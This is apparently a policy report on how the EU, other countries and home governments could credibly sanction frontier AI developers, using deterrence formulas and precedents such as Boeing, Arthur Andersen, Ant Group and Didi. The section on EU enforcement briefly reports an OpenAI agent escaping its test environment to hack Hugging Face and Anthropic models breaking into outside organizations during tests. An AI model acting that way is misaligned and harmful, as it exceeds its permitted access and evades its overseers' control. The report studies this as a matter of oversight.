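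Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives a rough idea of how much revenue a developer could lose in a foreign market. It earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though mostly from advertising. The EU is only part of that region, so suppose a frontier developer earns 15 percent of its revenue in the EU. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, losing that market would cost about $10 billion a year in sales.

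The loss of profit would be smaller, because the developer would no longer need chips to serve Europeans and, while chips are scarce, could use them for customers elsewhere.

A single country usually has much less leverage. In December 2024 Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period. That implies revenue of less than €1 million.

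A ban also harms the country that imposes it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied professional programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub during Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The harm was brief partly because people could get around the block. A tighter ban on the more capable models of 2026 would presumably do more harm.

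### Italy, DeepSeek and Grok

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

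These changes were inexpensive, and OpenAI probably made them to protect its business across the EU rather than its tiny Italian revenue. The same law applies throughout the EU, and within two weeks European privacy regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

| Country and service | Dates of restriction | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 31 to April 28, 2023 | GDPR | OpenAI made changes and returned |
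| Italy, DeepSeek | From January 30, 2025 | GDPR | DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it; many Italians could still use its website |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | February 15 to April 28, 2025 | National privacy law | DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed |
| Indonesia, Grok | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | 2020 rules for online services | Conditional return after written promises |
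| Malaysia, Grok | January 11 to 23, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Return after new safeguards |
| Philippines, Grok | Mid-January to January 21, 2026 | Cybercrime and child-protection laws | Return after promised changes |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could still run the model themselves or use it through American cloud companies. South Korea had more success with DeepSeek, which agreed to suspend new downloads and then changed its privacy policy.

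The three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. In mid-January X, the social network that hosts Grok, stopped it from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The blocks were probably only part of the reason, because regulators in Britain and California had also opened investigations. The European Commission opened one that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

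These cases show that a developer will often make an easy change to return to even a small market. They are weak evidence of how developers would respond to more burdensome demands, because no regulator asked a developer to withdraw its best model permanently or delay its next one. A developer facing such a demand might well leave the market instead.

Users could also get around most of these blocks. A VPN makes someone in Jakarta appear to be in another country, and a company can buy software from a foreign supplier that sends requests to the banned model in the background. Large businesses would mostly obey a ban, because they have more to lose. A ban could therefore take away much of a developer's revenue in a country but still leave the country exposed to a dangerous model.

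### What the EU can do to a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that the office is meant to use in sequence. It can demand documents, then test the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and then request changes.

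The strongest of these requests are in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case.

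*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer for ignoring a request. The fine can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue, it is weak against a company that is growing fast. If Anthropic had earned $1.4 billion in every quarter of 2025, as it did in the third, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $170 million, or 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 could be about $1.5 billion, because it would be based on 2026 revenue.

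Even that fine could be less than the cost of obeying. A company of Anthropic's size might lose several billion dollars a year by withdrawing a model that brought in most of its European revenue. A developer that expected only one fine could save money by refusing. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make refusal more expensive, but it sets no rate for them.

Neither article specifies how the Commission would block a model whose developer refused to withdraw it. The act separately gives the AI Office the powers of a product safety authority over applications, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. Those powers include ordering a product off the market, and they may be more useful than Article 93 against a defiant company.

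In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus amended the act, postponing many duties for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not change Articles 93 and 101. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, which gives the EU a specific rule against what users did with Grok.

### How the EU has used these powers

The AI Office began enforcement just after two serious incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies before its powers took effect.

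The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

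OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use every available power, including removing models from the market. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a request to withdraw a model.

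The EU may not have the authority to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that the act therefore doesn't cover the escapes. But Article 55 tells developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that could arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A court may have to decide which provision applies when a model escapes during a test.

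The office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Earlier enforcement against online platforms was slow. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The Commission would have to move much faster to remove a dangerous AI model while people were still using it.

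Withdrawing the model from the European market would not stop the developer from selling it in the US or using it internally to help build a successor. Losing European revenue would leave less money for training, but investors might make up the difference. Only a government that could cut off the developer's supply of chips could directly restrict its training.

### Retaliation

The developer's home government may punish a country that acts against the developer. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The dispute was about money rather than safety, but it shows how quickly a country that depends on American trade can give way.

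The EU has been harder to intimidate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Later that month the US denied visas to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and to four Europeans who campaign against online hate and disinformation. The US trade office also threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target.

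The Commission kept fining large technology companies, with EU fines totaling billions of euros in one week in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after one of these fines, against Google (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU would therefore probably fine a protected AI developer if it had a strong case. It is harder to predict whether the EU would order a leading American model out of Europe, which would hurt the developer more and deprive European customers of a product they use.

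The US could also retaliate by withholding other models, as European officials know from its June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. If the EU banned one American model and the US responded by withholding the best tools for finding security flaws, Europe could end up less safe.

A narrower measure would carry less risk. The Commission could restrict a model's most dangerous functions, or require the same safeguard from every developer, including Mistral. The US would then find it harder to portray the measure as an attack on American companies.

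### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for when a developer's own government fails to regulate it. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards, check whether each country had adopted and enforced them, and certify countries. Each country would still regulate its own companies. The system would not cover military AI.

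Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries. A government that protected a reckless developer would therefore put all its AI companies at risk of losing foreign customers. Careful companies would have a strong reason to lobby for better regulation at home.

Under one possible standard in the proposal, each country would license models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data center that served an unlicensed developer could lose its own license. Domestic regulators would inspect the companies, which would reduce the risk of foreign inspectors learning their technical secrets.

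Each country would normally like the others to bear the cost of punishing a violator. To counter this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept importing from a violator would then risk its own certification, so governments would have to organize to avoid enforcement. The researchers acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to start and could collapse if a few large markets left.

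The import ban looks less practical now than it did in 2023. Companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so a ban on every product that embodies uncertified AI could cover a large share of a country's exports. Customs officers would have no way to tell which model a company had used to help design a car part. A ban on the models and on services that depend directly on them would be easier to enforce.

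### The precedent in aviation

Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines but cannot ground them. National regulators act on its standards. If the FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short of them, it can restrict that country's airlines in the US.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add any, much as the asset cap on Wells Fargo let the bank keep operating but limited its growth. American airlines remained free to expand. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

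The EU goes further and publishes a list of banned airlines. In July 2007, after several crashes, it banned all Indonesian airlines. It cleared the first four in 2009 and the last in 2018. Indonesia needed European approval much more than Europe needed Indonesian airlines, and travelers could choose other carriers.

Sanctions like these are less effective against a powerful country that is willing to do without the market. In April 2022 the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its air safety list because Russia was letting them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. The airlines had already lost access to EU airspace over the invasion of Ukraine, and they kept flying inside Russia.

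But foreign regulators have also acted against an American national champion. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, the FAA at first said the plane was safe to fly. China grounded it on March 11 and the EU on March 12. The FAA followed on March 13, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. Foreign pressure was probably not the only reason, but by then the US was one of the few large countries still allowing the plane to fly.

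AI regulators would rarely have such clear evidence. Two aircraft of the same type had already crashed, whereas officials might want to withdraw a model before it had harmed anyone. A ban on an aircraft is also easier to enforce, because inspectors can stop it at the airport, while a model's answers arrive over the internet from servers abroad. But the Boeing case suggests that a home government finds it much harder to keep protecting a company once several large markets act within days of each other.

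### Limits from trade law

World Trade Organization rules restrict discrimination against foreign goods and services, but make exceptions for public safety and essential security interests. A country relying on the safety exception may have to show that its measure is necessary. Trade judges weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure advances that goal and restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

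Trager and colleagues think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass this test if they reduced the risk. A country acting alone would have a weaker case. It would struggle to defend a ban on an American model if a domestic model with the same abilities and safeguards stayed on sale. It might also have to explain why a filter or an age check would not have been enough.

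A country that lost such a case would probably not face a quick penalty. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. For now, the threat of American tariffs constrains governments more than trade law does.

### How a treaty would change the threat

Several countries acting together could threaten a much larger loss. Suppose Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together provide about 15 percent of a developer's revenue, as much as the EU does. If they and the EU all banned the developer, it would lose 30 percent of its sales. The developer would also find a joint ban harder to get around, because it could not sell in one of these markets through a company in another.

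A joint ban would also be easier for each country to bear. If Germany alone banned a model, its carmakers would have to compete with Japanese ones that still used it. Under a joint ban, both countries' carmakers would lose the model, though American carmakers would keep it. The countries in the ban could reduce the harm by agreeing in advance to share access to safe models, or to compensate those that lost most.

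The home government could still try to split the group by threatening its most dependent member. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, which would help members resist, because any that backed down would risk losing their own access to the other markets. But if the EU or another member with a large market gave in, the others might decide that the ban was no longer worth keeping.

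The threat would be stronger if the home government had signed the treaty too. The other parties could then point to limits it had accepted, which would make it harder for that government to justify retaliating and would strengthen their case under trade law. The parties could also agree on the steps in advance, starting with a deadline for the home regulator to act, so that the home government had a chance to deal with the developer before other countries stepped in. A freeze on new sales would follow, and then a full ban. A short, fixed timetable would avoid the two years of investigation that X faced.

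A small group of countries could start without waiting for worldwide agreement. Trager and colleagues describe a club of aligned countries that set their own standards, which would be quicker to create but might have less legitimacy elsewhere. The EU is seeking a broader, global AI pact, and it renewed its push after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress on the subject but warned that it would take time.

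## When is a threat to destroy a national champion believable?

A government's threat to destroy a national champion is seldom believable, because the company can see how much the government would lose by carrying it out. A suspension of a few weeks may deter the company better, even though it would do far less damage. The threat of closure becomes more believable if the company has already defied a milder sanction, or if rivals could quickly take over its customers. China has badly hurt two of its own champions without closing either, and in both cases the company's defiance of officials seems to have mattered at least as much as harm to the public in the decision to punish it.

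### What a developer expects to lose

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model without the safety tests that the law requires. It would gain by reaching customers sooner. Its risk depends on how likely the regulator is to find out, how likely the regulator then is to impose the sanction, and how much the sanction would cost. A developer that cares only about money will obey if the average cost of breaking the rule is more than the gain:

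p × q × L > g

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, q is the chance that it then imposes the sanction, L is the developer's loss from the sanction, and g is its gain from the violation.

John Coffee's *No Soul to Damn* (1981) gives a simpler calculation that combines the chances of detection and punishment. If a company would gain $1 million from a crime and has a 25 percent chance of conviction, the penalty must be more than $4 million to deter it. With a national champion, it helps to keep the two chances separate, because the company may escape punishment even when everyone knows about the violation.

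Many managers obey the law because they think they should, but they may still need to know that cheats will be punished. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War. He concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. AI developers are in a similar position, since a careful one loses customers to any rival that skips the tests and goes unpunished.

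### Reasoning backward from the regulator's choice

The developer can estimate q by imagining what officials would do after a violation. By then it is too late to prevent the violation, so the regulator gains from the sanction only if it averts further harm (h) or deters future violations (d). Against this, the regulator has to weigh the services that customers would lose (s), the financial damage to lenders, suppliers and investors (f), and the ground that the country would lose to foreign rivals (r). It will carry out the threat only if

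h + d > s + f + r

The developer doesn't know exactly how officials will judge these amounts. From its point of view, q is the chance that they will find the left side larger.

A heavier sanction usually raises the costs on the right-hand side as well as L. Closing a company hurts its owners more than suspending one product does, but it also takes services away from more people and leaves more debts unpaid. So q tends to fall as L rises. British officials feared a global crisis if HSBC lost its charter, and Japan rescued TEPCO because it needed the company's electricity.

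The deterrent value of closing a frontier developer depends on how many others remain. If a country has five, closing one gives the other four a strong reason to follow the rules, but if it has only one, closing it leaves no domestic developer to deter.

Coffee described how a hypothetical company could make officials feel these costs when a judge plans to fine it $25 million. The company tells politicians, unions and community leaders that it may have to close its local plants, and the judge soon receives letters, newspaper editorials and calls from members of Congress. In a real case from 1979, the Federal Trade Commission accepted an outcome that it had gone to court to prevent, mainly because a plant closure had put 1,500 people out of work.

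Officials can be reluctant to seek the maximum penalty even when it is small. Between 1967 and 1970, the largest possible antitrust fine was $50,000 per count, and the Justice Department asked for it in less than a third of the cases it won. Diamantis (2018) argues in *Clockwork Corporations* that prosecutors are now reluctant because many companies are hard to convict without destroying them. They offer these companies deferred prosecution agreements instead, which he argues leaves corporations punished too little.

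### A suspension compared with revocation

A hypothetical developer is worth $900 billion and takes in $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. It would gain $4 billion by skipping the tests, and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of finding out. If that happened, the developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that officials would suspend its models for 60 days, which would cost it about $11 billion in revenue. It puts the chance of revocation at only 0.5 percent.

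| | 60-day suspension | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss (L) | $11 billion | $900 billion |
| Chance that officials impose it after detection (q) | 80% | 0.5% |
| Expected penalty (p × q × L) | $4.4 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Is that more than the $4 billion gain? | Yes | No |
| Smallest q that would deter | About 73% | About 0.9% |

The suspension would cost the developer about 1 percent as much as revocation, but its expected penalty is nearly twice as large.

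The margin is thin, though. A developer might save some money on computing while its models were off, and if that lowered the cost of the suspension to $9 billion, the expected penalty would fall to $3.6 billion and no longer deter. But some customers would switch permanently to a rival, which would add to the loss. A regulator could allow for this uncertainty by threatening a longer suspension. Suspending the developer for 90 days would cost it about $17 billion in revenue, and the threat would still deter if the chance of its use fell to 50 percent.

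The government would only have to raise the chance of revocation from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 110 for the threat to work. If managers reasoned according to the formula, even a very small chance that a regulator would close their company would deter them from almost anything.

### Why a tiny chance of ruin may not move managers

In practice, no manager can tell a 0.5 percent chance from a 0.9 percent one. No government has revoked a frontier developer's license, so managers have no record to estimate the odds from. Coffee thought that when people can't calculate a risk, their attitude to risk determines how they respond. A cautious executive may worry about a small chance of ruin more than the formula implies, while a bolder one will treat it as zero.

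The people who run frontier developers are probably bolder than average, since they have bet enormous sums on an unproven technology. Coffee cited experiments in which business people accepted more risk when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone. He suspected this was because groups were more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. But some groups in such experiments became more cautious, so it is hard to predict what a board would do.

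The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. It multiplies a tiny chance by $900 billion, but nobody making the decision would personally lose that much. A chief executive might lose a fortune and a job, while a product manager might lose some shares and find work at a rival within weeks. For these people, the closure of the company may not be much worse than an ordinary failure.

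Coffee gives the example of a middle manager who has a 50 percent chance of being fired for missing a profit target. The manager could meet the target by breaking the law, with a 40 percent risk that the authorities will catch the company. Breaking the law may be in the manager's interest even though it is a bad risk for the company. Coffee thought most corporate crime began at this level, among people under pressure from superiors who asked only about results.

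Releasing a frontier model is somewhat different, because top executives make the decision and own a lot of shares. But they rely on what their staff tell them. Coffee warned that engineers devoted to a project may suppress bad safety findings out of loyalty to their team, and this could easily happen at an AI company racing to finish a model. Threatening the company would do little to prevent this. Personal penalties might do more, such as the FRONTIER Act's prison terms for people who willfully break an emergency order.

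### The deterrence trap

A regulator that cannot make revocation more likely might try to make the penalty larger, but a company can lose only what it has. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 percent chance of conviction. A fine would have to be more than $12.5 million to deter it, and the company could not pay that much. Similarly, if a $500,000 fine would bankrupt a small firm, a $5 million fine would not deter it any more than the smaller one.

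The threat also fails to deter the imaginary developer, despite its size. With a 50 percent chance of detection (p) and a 0.5 percent chance of revocation if detected (q), the developer would need to have more than $1.6 trillion to lose before the expected loss exceeded its $4 billion gain, but it is worth only $900 billion. The regulator has to raise p by inspecting more closely, or q by choosing a sanction it is more willing to use.

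The threat of losing its license is less likely to deter a developer that is running out of money or falling behind its competitors. Such a developer has a strong reason to cut corners, and it may expect to fail anyway unless its next model succeeds, so it would lose little if its license were revoked.

### How extreme penalties encourage concealment

A very large penalty can make violations harder to detect. An employee who thinks everyone will lose their jobs if a failed safety test is reported has a good reason to keep quiet. In the example, if fear of the 60-day suspension reduced the chance of detection from 50 to 45 percent, the expected penalty would drop just below $4 billion and the suspension would no longer deter the violation.

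AI regulators would be especially vulnerable if companies withheld information, because developers run many of the tests and know their models best. Ayres and Braithwaite found that inspectors got more information when they were friendly than when they arrived like tough law enforcers. Safety directors at coal mines, for instance, took friendly inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix, and showed them where to find the files. But people gave information partly because they feared punishment themselves, so an agency that never punished anyone would lose the advantage of being friendly.

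Extreme penalties can also frighten innocent companies into giving in. In 1978 prosecutors charged the main American makers of cardboard boxes with fixing prices. Customers then sued, and most of the companies settled, paying an estimated total of $310 million. Two of the largest fought the criminal charges and won. Coffee suspected that only the biggest companies could afford to wait for a verdict, since lenders are wary of a borrower that might owe a ruinous sum. An AI developer threatened with revocation might similarly accept demands it could have defeated in court.

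### How a pyramid of penalties makes revocation more believable

Ayres and Braithwaite called their ladder of penalties an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts by cooperating, moves up a step each time the company refuses to comply, and returns to cooperation once the company reforms. They drew a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the wide base.

The pyramid makes revocation more useful because a threat too weak to prevent the original violation can still be strong enough to enforce a suspension. Suppose officials suspend the imaginary developer for 60 days, and it refuses to switch off its models. The refusal is public, so detection is certain. Officials who would never have closed the company over skipped tests may now fear losing control of the whole industry. If the chance of revocation rises to 5 percent, defiance costs the developer $45 billion on average and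 saves it only $11 billion. Even a 1.3 percent chance would make it cheaper to obey.

Rising penalties also discourage stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss an economic model by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin in which companies profit by delaying and bargaining, even when obeying the rule would cost them less than the eventual penalty. Delay postpones their costs and may win them concessions, but it becomes much less attractive if the penalty grows while they bargain.

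A few companies may ignore every threat. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the government close them down. Revocation still stops such owners from operating, whether or not they believed the threat.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected that a tougher penalty at the top of the pyramid would lead to more cooperation at the bottom, but they had little evidence for this. Braithwaite also left open how far regulators can bluff. Bluffing would probably work less well on a large developer than on a nursing home, because the developer can hire lawyers who know exactly how often an agency has used its powers. Braithwaite has since qualified the theory. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite 2014) describes cases in which violence at the top of a pyramid does more harm than good, and Braithwaite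 (2018) sees dangers in both too much deterrence and too little.

Another weakness of the pyramid for AI is that climbing it takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails if a regulator deals just once with a company that cares only about profit. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is somewhat similar to a one-time dealing, because the developer cannot take them back. A regulator that began with a warning letter might be too late to prevent the harm, so for violations like this it would need to start near the top of the pyramid.

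### Did prosecution kill Arthur Andersen?

Officials who worry about destroying a company often think of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. As the Securities and Exchange Commission began to investigate, Andersen's partners and employees urged staff to destroy Enron records quickly.

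Prosecutors gave Andersen several chances to avoid a trial, according to the legal scholar Samuel Buell (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non Prosecution Agreements*). The firm rejected a plea deal and then a deferred prosecution agreement, and demanded that the Justice Department clear it completely. Prosecutors indicted it in March 2002 and offered the agreement again, but it still refused. Andersen may have been betting that the government would back down. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey 2003) describes the firm's aggressive campaign to win over the public, which featured its employees.

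A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it. About 28,000 people lost their jobs in the US alone, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. The court itself imposed a $500,000 fine and five years of probation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. It did so because the judge had given the jury inaccurate instructions on the law, as O'Connell and Patry's *Andersen v. U.S.* explains.

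The indictment was probably not the only cause of Arthur Andersen's collapse. An auditor's business depends on trust, and Andersen had already lost much of it through the Enron scandal. Clients were leaving in large numbers before the indictment, according to Mises Daily, a publication that favors free markets.

Andersen was also unusual. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, studied publicly traded companies convicted of crimes in the US from 2001 to 2010 and found that none had failed because of its conviction. Of the 51 companies counted in a draft of the study, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged on good terms, and four had failed for other reasons, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*.

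Markoff's finding that none of 51 convicted companies failed is reassuring, but it may understate the danger. His sample left out companies that were offered deferred prosecution, and these probably included some that a conviction would have hurt most. It also left out Andersen, which was a private partnership. The sample is fairly small, too. If each conviction had a 5 percent chance of destroying the company, there would still be about a 7 percent chance that all 51 would survive.

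Markoff makes an exception for convictions that threaten a company's core business, where he would keep deferred prosecution. Andersen fits the exception because auditing was its core business. A drug company that lost its right to sell to Medicare would fit it too.

For AI, the study suggests that prosecutors could convict a developer of lying to regulators without destroying it, as long as the conviction did not cost it the right to sell models. That would give prosecutors less reason to hold back, but it would also make a conviction less frightening to developers. The finding does not suggest that a developer would survive revocation, which deliberately takes away its core business.

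### Why officials might spare an AI developer

AI companies have tied themselves closely to other large companies. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. Cloud companies are often investors as well as suppliers. Microsoft then owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while renting it computers. If the government closed either developer, its suppliers would lose both a major customer and the value of their shares in it.

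These ties increase the financial damage from revocation, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Most of the $1.4 trillion was for computing that suppliers had not yet delivered, and they could rent some of what they had built to other customers.

A short suspension would do much less financial damage, because the contracts would stay in force. The developer would still have to pay for computers it couldn't use to serve customers, which would add to its loss and so to the deterrent. But these bills might bankrupt a developer with little cash, so a regulator that wanted only a suspension would first have to check that the developer could pay them.

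Officials also hesitate to lose a product that the military uses, as the Pentagon's gradual removal of Claude suggests. A regulator could make them more willing to act by exempting the military from a suspension, though the model the military kept using might still be dangerous.

Perhaps the most powerful argument a developer can make for leniency is that every week it spends off the market helps Chinese companies catch up. This argument is weakest against a suspension that covers only sales, because the developer's researchers can keep working. It is stronger against a ban on training and strongest against revocation. Even after revocation, though, many of the company's researchers and rented chips would presumably move to other American developers, so the country would lose less than the company.

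Foreign relations can also make the threat less believable. Trump reversed the order against ZTE during trade talks with China, and a future president might spare a developer because a foreign partner asked.

### Why close rivals make the threat stronger

The government can more easily act against a developer when others sell a similar product, as OpenAI did when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry. He said the US had at least five major frontier developers and others would take the place of any that failed. Sam Altman said much the same about OpenAI, adding that it should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. Letting a company fail is easier than closing a healthy one, but both men assumed that customers could switch to another developer.

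A suspension also hurts a developer more when it has close rivals, because its customers can leave at once and some will stay away after the suspension ends. A competitive market therefore raises both q and L, whereas most ways of making a sanction harsher raise L but lower q. This gives a government that wants credible safety sanctions a good reason to keep several developers in business.

A rival can replace a developer only if it has a good enough model and enough spare computing capacity to serve the extra customers. The threat is least believable when the developer's model is far ahead of the others, as Mythos seemed to be in April 2026, which may also be when the model is most dangerous.

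The 2026 actions against Anthropic gave American developers reason to think the government will sometimes act against one of them. But neither action punished a breach of a safety rule, so developers learned little about q for such breaches.

### Ant Group and Didi

China has punished companies that it once celebrated. Ant Group runs Alipay, one of the country's two main payment apps, and in late 2020 it was about to hold the largest stock market debut ever, at a valuation of $280 billion. On October 24 its founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's "outdated supervision" of finance in front of bankers and regulators, according to *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020).

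Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's top executives, and on November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the listing. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange cited the meeting and a change in financial regulation, and told Ant that it might no longer qualify to list.

In December four regulators accused Ant of defying compliance requirements, exploiting gaps between rules, shutting out competitors and harming consumers, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. They ordered it to reform its payments, credit reporting, lending and investment businesses, and to form a financial holding company with enough capital. They also told it to keep its services running normally, so users could keep paying with Alipay while Ant's owners took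 the loss.

Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), less than its profit in a recent quarter, according to *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023). Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that the official grounds included failures in corporate governance, consumer protection and controls on money laundering. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, about $200 billion less than in 2020. That loss was roughly 200 times the fine, though a weaker stock market accounts for some of it.

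Many observers thought the government was punishing Ma for his speech. The Pekingnology newsletter's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* argued instead that the regulators' complaints were "too technical to be persecution". Both views may be partly right. Regulators had serious concerns about Ant's lending, but they stopped the sale ten days after the speech, which makes it hard to believe the speech had no effect.

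Didi had about 90 percent of China's ride-hailing market. It sold shares in New York on June 30, 2021, although officials had urged it to wait for a data security review, according to Reuters' sources (Daily Sabah, 2022). China's internet regulator opened an investigation two days later. The regulator soon stopped Didi from registering new users and had its app removed from app stores, but existing users could still order rides.

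Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, and the regulator fined it $1.2 billion the next month, according to TechNode (2023). The 18-month ban on Didi registering new users, which worked much like the Wells Fargo asset cap, ended in January 2023. By then Didi's market share had fallen to about 70 percent (Caixin, *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users*, 2023), but it was still the market leader (South China Morning Post, *Didi's relaunch of user sign-ups bodes well for its ride-hailing business*).

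The regulator listed 16 violations by Didi, mostly collecting too much personal data, in the official statement translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022). It also accused the company of "feigning compliance", evading supervision, and threatening national security in ways the regulator refused to make public. It fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan each.

The regulator said Didi's violations began in June 2015, but officials let six years pass and then acted within two days of its New York listing. They may have sincerely feared that American authorities would obtain Chinese data. Still, Didi's decision to ignore Chinese officials probably mattered more than its treatment of passengers' privacy.

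Both Ant and Didi could be replaced. Tencent ran a rival payment service, and other ride-hailing companies picked up Didi's lost customers. But the crackdown still hurt China. Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, lost more than $600 billion in market value after the crackdown began, and some investors called China's whole tech sector uninvestable. By 2023 the government was courting Ant's founder, Jack Ma, to show that it supported private business.

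In the US, too, open defiance seems to have made officials more willing to act, since both of the 2026 actions against Anthropic followed a refusal. A safety regulator could use this by turning a general rule into a direct order. A developer that quietly skips a test may expect officials to overlook it, but ignoring a public order to complete the test by a certain date challenges the government's authority. However, officials might then punish a careful developer for arguing with them and excuse a reckless one because it obeys.

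## Can a developer be shut down without losing what others depend on?

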